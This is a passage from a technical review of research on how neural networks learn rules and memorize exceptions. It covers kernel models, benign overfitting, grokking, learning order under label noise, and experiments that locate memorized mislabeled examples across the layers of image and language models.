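The simplest learner in the model is linear, with one weight for each input number, like the teacher. The others are kernel learners, each equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer is random and never trained, in the limit where that layer has far more neurons than there are input numbers or examples. All the learners minimize a loss plus a regularization penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger $\lambda$ makes the learner fit individual labels less closely.

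The table gives results calculated from the model's formulas for one setting, with 10% random labels and twice as many teacher-labeled examples as input dimensions. The loss is the squared difference between output and label. ReLU neurons, like those in the digit network, never output a negative number.

| Learner | Regularization | Generalization error | Memorization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | almost none | 22.9% | 19.6% |
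| Linear | best for new inputs | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| ReLU kernel | almost none | 21.2% | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | best for new inputs | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Best-matched kernel | almost none | 20.8% | 0% |

No method could get a generalization error below 20.1% with these data. All the learners in the table come fairly close to this limit, and they differ far more in how much they memorize. The best-matched kernel generalizes well and memorizes the exceptions at the same time, while the linear learner does one at the expense of the other.

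### Capacity as a shared resource

The linear learner has to trade off learning the rule against memorizing the exceptions because it uses the same $d$ weights for both. With the squared loss and almost no regularization, it can fit every label as long as there are no more examples than weights. But when there are exactly as many examples as weights, its generalization error is 50%, no better than guessing, because fitting the random labels has distorted all its weights. With many more examples than weights, it learns the rule very well, but its memorization error rises toward 50%.

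Labels that follow the rule use less of this capacity than random ones. This is easier to see with the hinge loss, which penalizes an answer only if it is wrong or too close to the boundary between the two labels. A linear learner with this loss can fit up to two examples per weight if all the labels are random, and about 3.8, according to the model's formula, if only 10% are. Weights that follow the teacher already fit most of the labels, which leaves more room to fit the rest. Even so, no amount of regularization gave the linear learner reasonably low errors on both tasks.

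Over-parameterization eases the competition between learning the rule and memorizing the exceptions. Farné and colleagues varied the number of random neurons in the first layer and found that more neurons allowed lower errors on both tasks at once. Perfect memorization was possible only above a certain number. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, any nonlinear kernel can memorize every random label, but how well it learns the rule at the same time depends on the kernel.

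Two different random inputs with many dimensions are almost unrelated, so the kernel's similarity between them depends only on a constant and a linear part, which has strength $\mu_1^2$ and captures the rule. When an input is compared with itself, the nonlinear part of the kernel adds $\mu_\star^2$. Like the extra similarity of 1 in the worked example, this gives every training example a term of its own. The larger $\mu_\star^2$ is compared with $\mu_1^2$, the more the kernel stores labels individually instead of relying on what inputs have in common.

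With the squared loss, regularization and the private part have the same effect on new inputs. The generalization error depends on them only through their sum, $\lambda + \mu_\star^2$, relative to $\mu_1^2$, and it is lowest when

$$\frac{\lambda+\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1.$$

Both keep the linear part from fitting random labels. When the linear part doesn't fully explain a label, regularization leaves the remainder unfitted, while the private part stores it as a correction. A learner that has to memorize should therefore get all of the required sum from $\mu_\star^2$ and none from $\lambda$, as the best-matched kernel in the table does.

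With 10% random labels, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.94. For the ReLU kernel, $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ is only 0.36, so some regularization still improves its generalization but makes it forget a few labels. With 50% random labels, the right-hand side rises to 5.28, so the best private share is larger when there are more exceptions. A kernel whose private share is already above the best value memorizes everything but learns the rule less well, and a positive $\lambda$ makes it learn the rule even worse.

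The match is less neat with the hinge loss. The lowest generalization error then requires some regularization and costs some memorization, whatever the kernel.

### How fast the rule improves with more data

With enough data, a kernel learner trained with the squared loss predicts new inputs about as well when it memorizes all the randomly labeled exceptions as when it ignores them. Farné and colleagues show that its generalization error eventually falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, with the same constant for every kernel and every level of regularization.

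However, the best possible method improves faster, in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Four times as much data cuts its error to a quarter but only halves a kernel learner's error. Numerical results suggest that the hinge loss has the same limitation, though this remains a conjecture. A known training method could reach the faster rate, but it would not memorize the random labels.

Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach the faster rate and also memorize the labels, though they think a wide two-layer network with a trained first layer might. A system that combines the best rule learner with a lookup table of the training labels would do both, but it is not yet known whether ordinary training can produce a single network that does as well.

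### When overfitting is benign

The Rules-and-Facts model includes memorization as part of the task. Earlier theorists treated it as a side effect and asked when it was harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) answers this question for linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. With more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, including the noise. The paper studies the set whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

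How one network can fit both a rule and its exceptions depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. In photographs, for example, overall brightness may vary a lot from image to image, while a particular pattern of fine grain varies very little. If there are many low-variance directions, the network can spread the noise it fits over all of them. New inputs barely vary in any one of these directions, so the stored noise has little effect on the network's predictions.

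To make this precise, let $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances in the different directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks,

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}v_i}{v_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}v_i^2}.$$

Each measures how many directions there effectively are after the first $k$. If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions, and if a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. This splits the directions into $k^*$ important ones and a long tail. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds an error of

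$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Overfitting is benign if both terms go to zero as the data grow, and if $r_0/n$ does too. In other words, there have to be few important directions compared with the number of examples, and far more unimportant directions than examples. The condition on $r_0$ keeps the total variance small enough that the fit doesn't distort the rule itself.

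Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then $k^*$ is 10, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001, and $r_0/n$ is 0.02, so fitting the noise adds very little test error. If there were only 2,000 low-variance directions, the added error would remain substantial because the noise would be spread over too few directions.

The million weak directions also create a private term like the one in the worked example. Across all of them, an input's similarity to itself is about 10, while its similarity to a different input is typically about 0.01. The combination of directions is therefore nearly specific to one example, although no single direction is. An exception can have its own correction spread over a million weights, so a search for a few responsible weights would find nothing.

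The conditions are demanding. If the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, the variances have to shrink at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Many more patterns work if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. For example, a few directions can have large variance while all the others share the same small variance, as long as it isn't exponentially small.

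Benign overfitting is also a stronger claim than the experiments on mislabeled images support, because it requires the harm from noise to vanish as the data grow. In those experiments, label noise clearly lowered the test accuracy of the digit classifiers and of Zhang and colleagues' networks. These results fit the worked example, where exceptions weaken the rule without destroying it.

### What fixed features leave out

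The linear theory requires that the model can express the rule. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the true relation isn't linear in the model's inputs, the smallest-weight fit generally fails to approach the best linear predictor, even when the variances follow a textbook benign pattern. Classifiers raise a further problem because they are judged by the labels they choose, not by squared error. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the theory is much less developed for classification, even with linear models.

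The most important assumption in all these models is that the features are fixed before training, which only decides how much weight each one gets. This is nearly true of deep networks that are extremely wide and start from suitable random weights, because training changes their features so little that their output is almost a linear function of the weights. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorems don't apply even there, because the theorems require inputs built from statistically independent components, and they call the setting "somewhat unrealistic".

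Ordinary networks learn their features, and exceptions can influence which features they learn. In image classifiers, for instance, mislabeled examples tend to push the weights in directions opposed to those from correctly labeled ones. A model with fixed features can describe competition over each feature's weight, but it can't describe an exception that changes the features the rule depends on.

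Farné and colleagues tested what happens when a network learns its features. They took images of cats (labeled +1), dogs (labeled −1) and automobiles (labeled at random) from CIFAR-10. The training set had 6,144 images, 1,228 of them automobiles. They trained a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network, each with about 2.7 million parameters, then froze the features and refitted only the output weights at many levels of regularization. For comparison, they did the same with a two-layer network whose features were random.

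With random features, the output weights that did best on new cats and dogs gave the wrong label for a substantial fraction of the automobiles. Trained two-layer features improved both results, but there was still a trade-off between them. With trained four-layer features, the output weights that did best on new cats and dogs also returned every automobile label correctly. Learned features can therefore fit both the rule and its exceptions, as the best-matched kernel does in theory, but it isn't known how training produces these features or whether depth is the reason they work.

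The experiment is easier than the theory's task in one respect. Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can detect that an image is an exception before identifying the individual image. In the Rules-and-Facts model, randomly labeled inputs come from the same distribution as inputs labeled by the rule. A cat labeled as a dog would be a harder test because it resembles many correctly labeled cats.

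Fixed-feature models also compute their output as a sum, so the correction for an exception can be subtracted, leaving the rule's answer. A deep network passes each layer's output through further nonlinear steps. An exception could change an early feature so that the rule's answer never forms, and then there would be no separate correction to subtract. Training a network on an ordering of items with one pair reversed is one way to test whether the rule's answer still forms.

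## Which is learned first, and does fitting exceptions damage the rule?

The fixed-feature models describe a trained network, so they can't show whether it learned the rule or the exceptions first. The order matters in practice because, if the rule comes first, stopping training early gives a network that has learned the rule and memorized few of the wrong labels. The digit classifiers behaved this way, reaching their best test accuracy around the sixth of 200 passes.

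### The rule first

The best-known evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). They trained a network on MNIST for one epoch from 100 different random starting points. The network classified some images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When they replaced the images with random noise, all the examples were about equally hard to classify. Real images would also be equally hard for a network that stored each example separately, so this one was probably using patterns that some images fit better than others. When only part of the training data was noise, accuracy on new images peaked early and then fell.

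In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network gave the true label even for many of the mislabeled images. Later it switched to the wrong labels it was being trained on.

The usual explanation, which the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) repeats, is that gradients from mislabeled examples point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel, while those from correctly labeled examples of a class add up. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes, whose inputs form two clusters. In each update, example $i$ moves the weights for class $c$ in proportion to

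$$x_i\,(y_{i,c}-p_{i,c}),$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if the given label is $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,c}$ is the probability the classifier currently gives to $c$. At first every probability is near 0.5, so all examples push equally hard, and the correctly labeled majority decides the direction.

Suppose 10 of 100 examples have wrong labels, and the classifier has learned to give the true class a probability of 0.95. Each of the 90 correctly labeled examples now has a weight of only 0.05 in the gradient, for a total of 4.5, while each mislabeled one has a weight of 0.95, for a total of 9.5. The mislabeled examples now dominate, and with enough input dimensions the classifier can fit them in directions that have little to do with the rule. The proof of this requires tight clusters and nearly as many dimensions as examples.

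Deep linear networks, which stack layers without any nonlinear step, follow the same order. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), they learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorize noise late.

Networks learn the rule before they memorize wrong labels, so mislabeled examples have a higher loss early in training. Engineers can use this to find suspicious labels, in addition to stopping training early. Liu and colleagues instead added a penalty that keeps the network close to its earlier answers, which prevented it from switching to the wrong labels.

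### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order. Their main task was modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with a fraction of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. The networks began to give these wrong answers before they gave the right answers to the other training sums. This happened with several optimizers, both in networks large enough to fit every training answer and in smaller ones. The lead was modest, and it was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

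Liu and Lu trained with full batches, meaning that every update used the whole training set. To explain the order, they split the gradient of the loss into a part $g_c$ from the correctly labeled ("clean") examples and a part $g_n$ from the mislabeled ("noisy") ones. If there are $N_c$ and $N_n$ of these, a small update lowers the loss per example in proportion to

$$s_c=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}.$$

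They found that the two parts partly opposed each other at the start of training, but that $s_c$ and $s_n$ were both positive. They argue that each mislabeled example can get a stronger push because $N_n$ is small. With small batches, the order should weaken or disappear, since each batch contains different mislabeled examples and the push toward any one wrong label isn't repeated.

This argument is incomplete, because a smaller group also contributes a smaller gradient. If the gradients from the correctly labeled examples pointed in a common direction, progress on each example would grow with the size of the group, and the network would normally learn them first. The argument therefore holds only while the network can't yet pick up what the correctly labeled examples have in common.

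Modular addition may put the correct examples at a disadvantage. Two correct sums that share a number never have the same answer, since 5 + *b* is different for every *b*. An untrained network responds similarly to sums that share a number, so training on one makes the network less likely to give the right answers to the others. A random wrong answer sometimes matches the answer to a similar sum, and then training on either example helps the network learn the other. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why the lead was larger with fewer wrong labels.

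Liu and Lu report the same order on MNIST, where it lasted for a single update:

| | Wrong labels returned | Correct labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| 5% mislabeled, epoch 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% mislabeled, epoch 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% mislabeled, epoch 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
| 20% mislabeled, epoch 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

These figures are weak evidence of memorization. A network that gives the true digit only 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time, so it would match a randomly chosen wrong label in about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of cases even if it had memorized nothing. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch, close to the 6.47% that Liu and Lu measured, and the results with 20% mislabeled fit equally well. After one update, the MNIST network was oddly worse than chance on the true digits, but it had memorized hardly any wrong labels.

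The result on modular addition is more solid. That experiment differs from the older ones in batch size, task, and usually optimizer. Batch size alone can't explain the reversal, because Liu and colleagues proved that the rule is still learned first in full-batch training. The task probably matters more. In their two clusters, the correct examples share a direction from the first update. In modular addition, the network reaches 100% accuracy on the training sums long before it does well on new ones, so at first it is memorizing the correct sums too. Liu and Lu's early comparison is therefore between two groups of memorized examples, and the network learns the rule after memorizing both.

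### Why a late rule can replace memorization

Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking. It is puzzling because a network that already fits its training data seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay supplies the reason. Weight decay is the penalty on squared weights that the kernel learners also had, so the network minimizes

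$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\ell_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares.

A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into output scores. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as how large a score it gives the correct answer per unit of weight norm. They assume that the network can fit the data with either a memorizing circuit or one that follows the rule, and that it learns the memorizing circuit faster. If the rule circuit is more efficient, training can further lower the sum of the prediction loss and the penalty on large weights by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

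The memorizing circuit must store something new for each additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The rule circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, above which training should favor the rule circuit.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition. They used random labels to get networks that only memorized, and large datasets to get networks that relied on the rule. To produce the same output score, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the rule networks needed the same norm regardless of dataset size. Efficiency varied a lot between random starting points.

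The hypothesis also predicted that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on only a few of its examples. The researchers had not seen this before, but it occurred when they tested it, and they call it ungrokking. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to almost zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate test accuracy.

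These successful predictions are good evidence that efficiency matters in modular addition. But grokking can also occur without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They expect less sharp transitions in realistic tasks, where many circuits of intermediate efficiency contribute to the answer.

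### What efficiency predicts for a few exceptions

The hypothesis compares two ways of fitting the same data, but a rule can't fit its own exceptions. Suppose there are $k$ exceptions among $D$ examples. Let $R$ be the squared norm that the rule needs and $q$ the squared norm needed to store one example. Memorizing everything costs $Dq$, while the rule plus a correction for each exception costs $R+kq$. The second is cheaper whenever

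$$D-k>\frac{R}{q}.$$

Whether the network learns the rule therefore depends on the number of examples that follow it. If there are enough of them, adding a few exceptions shouldn't make the network go back to memorizing everything.

Weight decay may still prevent the network from storing the exceptions. Suppose that storing one lowers the loss on it by $M$. This lowers the average loss by $M/D$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda q/2$, so it is worthwhile only if

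$$D<\frac{2M}{\lambda q}.$$

For example, with $M=10$, $q=2$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the limit is 10,000 examples. A network trained on 5,000 examples would store the exception, and one trained on 50,000 would give the rule's answer instead. An exception that appears ten times has ten times the effect on the average loss, so the network would still store it in a dataset ten times as large. Unlike the critical dataset size, this limit depends on the strength of weight decay. It doesn't depend on $k$ as long as $M$ and $q$ are the same for every exception.

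Some experiments fit this prediction. Liu and Lu found that networks had to be wider to fit all the wrong labels when weight decay was stronger. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image transformer on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Strong weight decay brought its accuracy on those labels close to zero.

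The effect of dataset size is less certain. The calculation assumes that training finds the lowest total, but AdamW, the optimizer Varma and colleagues used, rescales each weight's gradient. For weights used only for the exceptions, this could largely cancel the division by $D$. The calculation also assumes that the rule and the exceptions use separate weights, so it can't be evidence that they do.

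### Reading the rule from hidden layers

When a network fits many wrong labels, its test accuracy falls, but it may still contain the rule. Arpit and colleagues suggested that larger networks can fit noise without disturbing what they learn from real data. Larger networks were more accurate on new images when trained on MNIST with added noise, but size made no noticeable difference with random labels on CIFAR-10.

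Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, looked for the rule in the hidden layers. They redrew 20% to 100% of the training labels at random and trained seven combinations of network and image dataset. In most cases, they trained until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. At various points in training, they classified test images using only the output of one hidden layer. They call it latent generalization when this is more accurate than the network's own answers.

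Their main readout comes from an earlier paper of theirs, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). For each class, it takes the layer's outputs for all training images with that label, including the mislabeled ones, and finds the directions that account for 99% of their variation. If $h$ is the layer's output for a new image and $u_{c,1},u_{c,2},\dots$ are the directions for class $c$, the readout picks the class with the largest

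$$\sum_j (h\cdot u_{c,j})^2.$$

It picks the class whose directions come closest to containing the new output. A second, simpler readout uses only one direction per class.

Neither readout uses the true labels of the training images, but both can work because random errors are spread over all the classes. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class digit dataset are redrawn at random, about 28% of the images labeled "3" are still real 3s, while each other digit makes up about 8%.

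In most of the networks, the accuracy of the main readout rose with the network's own test accuracy, and both peaked at about the same time, early in training. Test accuracy then fell considerably as the network fitted the wrong labels. The accuracy of the readout from the best layer usually fell more slowly and settled at a higher level, so latent generalization also declined, but less than test accuracy did.

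Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the network's output weights with the single directions found for its last hidden layer. Without further training, this improved test accuracy in most cases. In several networks, the edited network matched about as many training labels as were true. If 40% of the labels were redrawn among ten classes, for instance, that would be 64%. This would be expected if the edited network gave most training images their true class. Much of the damage to the rule was therefore in how the output weights used the last layer's features, which were still useful. The edit worked less well for ResNet-18, a deeper network, and lowered its test accuracy when fewer labels were wrong.

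A readout can classify accurately from a hidden layer even if the network hasn't learned the rule, because the readout is itself a classifier fitted to the training data. Readouts from untrained networks scored well above chance. In the early layers of ResNet-18 with many wrong labels, the readout from the untrained network beat the best test accuracy the network reached. At 80% corruption, the main readout did better on untrained networks in three of the seven combinations. The single-direction readout did better on the untrained network in only one, so it is stronger evidence that training produced useful features.

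The results also depend on the choice of readout. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried logistic regression, which adjusts its weights to fit the corrupted labels. In most cases, the regression's accuracy on at least one layer fell along with the network's. The layers may therefore contain enough information to recover both the true classes and many of the wrong labels. When the researchers edited the output weights at epoch 40 and resumed ordinary training, accuracy often fell again, though two convolutional networks lost little when the number of wrong labels was small or moderate.

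Liu and Lu also recovered a rule hidden by wrong labels, but their method relies on knowing the mathematical form of modular addition.

### Testing for memorization without wrong labels

Becker and colleagues measured how much information a network's features contain about individual images, even when its class labels are all correct. They randomly assigned one of 100,000 labels to each of about 1.28 million ImageNet images. They then added an extra output layer, the random-label prediction head, to an image transformer to predict these labels from the network's features. Training on the random labels changed only the head's weights, while the rest of the network learned the ordinary classes.

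By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. A head trained on the features of an untrained network failed, so training had made the images much easier to tell apart.

However, the head stores the random labels itself, so its success shows only that the network's features distinguish the images well enough for it to do so. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the head's accuracy on an image and the image's memorization score. They argue that the score really measures whether the network can generalize to an image from the other images. Another reading is that the head's accuracy measures how distinguishable an image is, which differs from whether the network needs to train on that image to classify it correctly.

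They also used the head to discourage memorization, by penalizing the rest of the network when the head succeeded. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. When they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so that the head had nothing to learn, test accuracy did not improve. On CIFAR-100, the penalty left the head no better than chance and did not change training accuracy, but test accuracy fell. Part of this drop came from near-copies of training images in the test set, which memorization helps a network classify.

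The penalty's effect on the rule depended on what it kept the network from memorizing. When some ImageNet images had wrong labels, the penalty reduced accuracy on those images, kept it high on the others, and improved test accuracy. In a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, a network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. These results fit Feldman's argument that memorizing rare examples, unlike memorizing random errors, can help a network with new examples.

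Becker and colleagues also attached heads at different depths of the ImageNet network. Accuracy on the random labels was close to 0% after the first layer and rose in later layers. When they penalized only the last of the 12 layers, accuracy fell there but rose in layers 2 to 6. In a language model trained to classify questions, accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then declined. The depth at which features best distinguish individual examples therefore varies between networks, and training can shift it.

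## Are exceptions stored in particular layers?

Studies that replaced or retrained layers to see whether the exceptions survived have found little sign that the last layers alone store them. Many researchers who study image networks believe that early layers learn the rule and late layers memorize the exceptions, but the evidence for this comes largely from two earlier studies, published in 2021, that examined the output of each layer in trained networks.

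### Where the answer appears

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer for an image. To get a layer's answer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar outputs at that layer and took the most common label among them. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which every layer's answer matches the network's final answer. For example, if layers 1 to 5 give cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the network answers "cat", the prediction depth is 3 because layer 2 gives "dog".

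Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image datasets, holding out a different random tenth of the images each time. Clear images usually had a low prediction depth, while mislabeled or confusing images usually had a high one.

Each image was in the training set of some networks but not others, and its depth could differ between the two groups. Networks that had not trained on one picture of a bird against a blue sky classified it as an airplane from the early layers on, while networks that had trained on it classified it as a bird only in the late layers. Mislabeled images showed the same pattern.

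In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues randomized 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. As mislabeled images passed through the trained network, the readout first assigned more and more of them to their true class, then switched to the wrong labels in later layers. During training, the network's own predictions had also shifted from the true classes to the wrong labels.

But a high prediction depth doesn't prove memorization, because held-out images can also have one, and the network can't have memorized their labels. For some of these images, the late layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues picked 100 images that had a high depth when held out and a low depth when included in the training set. When these images were held out, the readout from layer 4 classified 98% of them correctly, compared with 25% for the full network. The selection exaggerates this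 difference, because a low depth in training means that early layers group the image with its true class.

The result also depends on the readout. When Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, it separated all the training images by label after the first convolution, so every training image would have had a prediction depth near the minimum. Logistic regression fits its own weights, so it can use faint differences between images that hardly affect which ones are nearest neighbors. The nearest-neighbor readout finds the layer where an image's output has become close to the outputs of its assigned class, but information about the label may be present much earlier.

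### Classes as clouds of points

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from geometry in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. In their main experiment, they shuffled half of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, until it had memorized the shuffled labels. At any layer, the outputs for 50 images of one class form a cloud of points. Classes are easier to separate when their clouds are more compact.

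They measured this with manifold capacity. Each of $P$ classes forms a cloud of points and is assigned at random to one of two sides. The more dimensions the space has, the more often a flat boundary can put every cloud on its assigned side. If $N$ is the number of dimensions at which such a boundary exists for half of the random assignments, the capacity is $P/N$. A flat boundary can separate about two random points per dimension, the same limit that applied to the linear learner with random labels, so clouds of 50 points with no structure have a capacity of about 2/50, or 0.04.

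The researchers grouped the mislabeled images by their wrong labels and, separately, by their true classes. When the images were grouped by wrong label, their capacity was near 0.04 in the early and middle layers and rose abruptly in the last few. Grouped by true class, they looked much like correctly labeled images until those last layers, where the classes became harder to separate again. The early layers therefore still grouped a cat labeled "dog" with other cats, even though the network output "dog".

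This suggested that undoing the late changes might repair the network. Stephenson and colleagues took the fully trained VGG-16 and reset one layer's weights to their values from an earlier epoch, a technique called layer rewinding. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer, while the three layers after it kept their final weights, brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best value reached during training. In ResNet-18, the last layer worked best when rewound to its random starting weights.

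These results are good evidence that much of the damage to the rule came from late weights. They fit Ketha and Ramaswamy's later finding that new output weights often improved test accuracy. But test accuracy measures how well the network applies the rule, not whether it still returns the wrong labels. Stephenson and colleagues did report training accuracy after rewinding, but only for the training set as a whole, so their experiment can't show where the exceptions are stored.

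### Gradients in every layer

Maini and colleagues studied exceptions directly by training two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and the larger ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer on images with 10% wrong labels. They ran three kinds of test on whole layers, then tested individual neurons. The neuron tests led them to conclude that memorization depends on a few neurons scattered across layers.

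In the first test, gradient accounting, they split each layer's gradient into a clean part $g_c$ and a mislabeled part $g_n$, as Liu and Lu later did for modular addition. $g_n$ didn't stand out in any layer, though it might have in the late layers if they did most of the memorizing. Throughout the network, the mislabeled tenth of the data contributed about as much gradient norm as all the clean examples together. In ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the mislabeled examples contributed only slightly less than the clean ones even when 1% of the labels were wrong.

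The two parts also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, stayed below −0.75 in all layers for most of epochs 10 to 30, when the network was learning the wrong labels. If the parts are equally long, their sum is about 0.71 times as long as either one at a cosine similarity of −0.75, and 0.32 times as long at −0.95.

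The conflict between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems about where exceptions are stored. Training stops changing the weights when the total gradient is zero, which requires $g_c$ and $g_n$ to cancel in every layer, wherever the exceptions are stored. As training approaches that point, the two parts must become closer to equal and opposite. The gradient from a mislabeled example can also oppose the rule in the weights that carry it, even if other weights store the example's label. Comparing the gradients therefore shows that mislabeled examples affect training in every layer, but not that every layer stores them.

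### Rewinding and retraining one layer

For their second test, Maini and colleagues rewound single layers, or blocks of layers in the two larger networks, to earlier epochs and measured accuracy on the clean and mislabeled training images separately. The networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until about epoch 30. Rewinding the final layers to an epoch before then had little effect, although it should have erased most of the wrong labels if those layers had stored them.

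Some other layers did matter, but which ones depended on the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third block was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Most of the layers that mattered for mislabeled images also mattered for clean ones, so they don't seem to be reserved for storing exceptions.

These results don't directly contradict those of Stephenson and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Rewinding a late layer could improve answers on new images while leaving many memorized labels in place. The experiments also differed in the share of wrong labels (10% versus 50%), number of classes, architectures and optimizer.

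Rewinding is a crude test. A layer that changed little after epoch 20 will pass it no matter what the layer stores. A layer can also fail because its old weights no longer fit the other layers, which kept changing.

The third test, layer retraining, avoids part of this problem. Maini and colleagues reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its random starting weights and froze all the others. They then trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again produced nearly 100% of the wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce them.

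For example, a network might be trained on a 7 that was labeled 3. If its early layers learn to give this image an output like that of a real 3, a new last layer that learns from ordinary 3s to answer "3" will also answer "3" for the mislabeled 7.

The test is conclusive only when the wrong labels return. If they don't, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found different weights that fit the clean examples equally well. When layer 5 of the MNIST network was retrained, the network reproduced over 70% of the wrong labels partway through, but fewer than 10% by the end. Despite the later drop, the temporary recovery shows that the other layers still contained most of the information about the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues nevertheless describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorizing mislabeled examples, which goes further than their own argument supports.

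The experiments reset only one layer at a time, so even if the network still gets the exceptions right after a reset, the exceptions could be stored redundantly across several layers.

Maini and colleagues repeated the test with atypical images, retraining each layer on typical images only. Every layer passed, and they concluded that memorization of atypical examples is even more dispersed. This result is less convincing than the one for mislabeled images, because the rule gives the right answer for some atypical images. They counted an image as atypical if its consistency score was below 0.5, so networks could get an atypical image right 40% of the time without training on it.

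### Twelve text tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, replaced several layers at once and worked with text instead of images. They took four 12-layer language models already trained on large amounts of text (BERT, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) and trained each one further on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting hate speech and sorting questions by topic. In each task, they gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label.

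They used four methods to locate the memorized labels:

- In layer retraining, they reset between 1 and 12 neighboring layers to their weights from before the task and retrained them on clean examples.
- In layer swapping, they replaced the same groups of layers with those of a twin trained on the true labels.
- They computed which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
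- They trained a small classifier (a probe) on each layer's output to detect whether an example was mislabeled. A jump in its accuracy from one layer to the next counted as evidence for the later layer.

Dankers and Titov first tested the methods on models where they knew which layers had memorized the wrong labels. They let the task with wrong labels change only two layers, while a second task trained the whole model. Swapping and retraining each ranked one of those two layers first almost every time. The gradient method and the probes did so in just over 60% of cases, compared with about 17% for guessing. The test favors swapping and retraining, because both work layer by layer, as the restriction on training did. It still gives a reason to trust them more, and few localization studies include any such check.

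In the main experiment, replacing any single layer erased few wrong labels. For most combinations of model and task, it erased less than 15% as many as replacing all 12 layers did. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, erasing all the wrong labels required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Replacing layers caused errors on only 0.3% of clean examples on average, so it removed exceptions without noticeably damaging the rest of what the model had learned.

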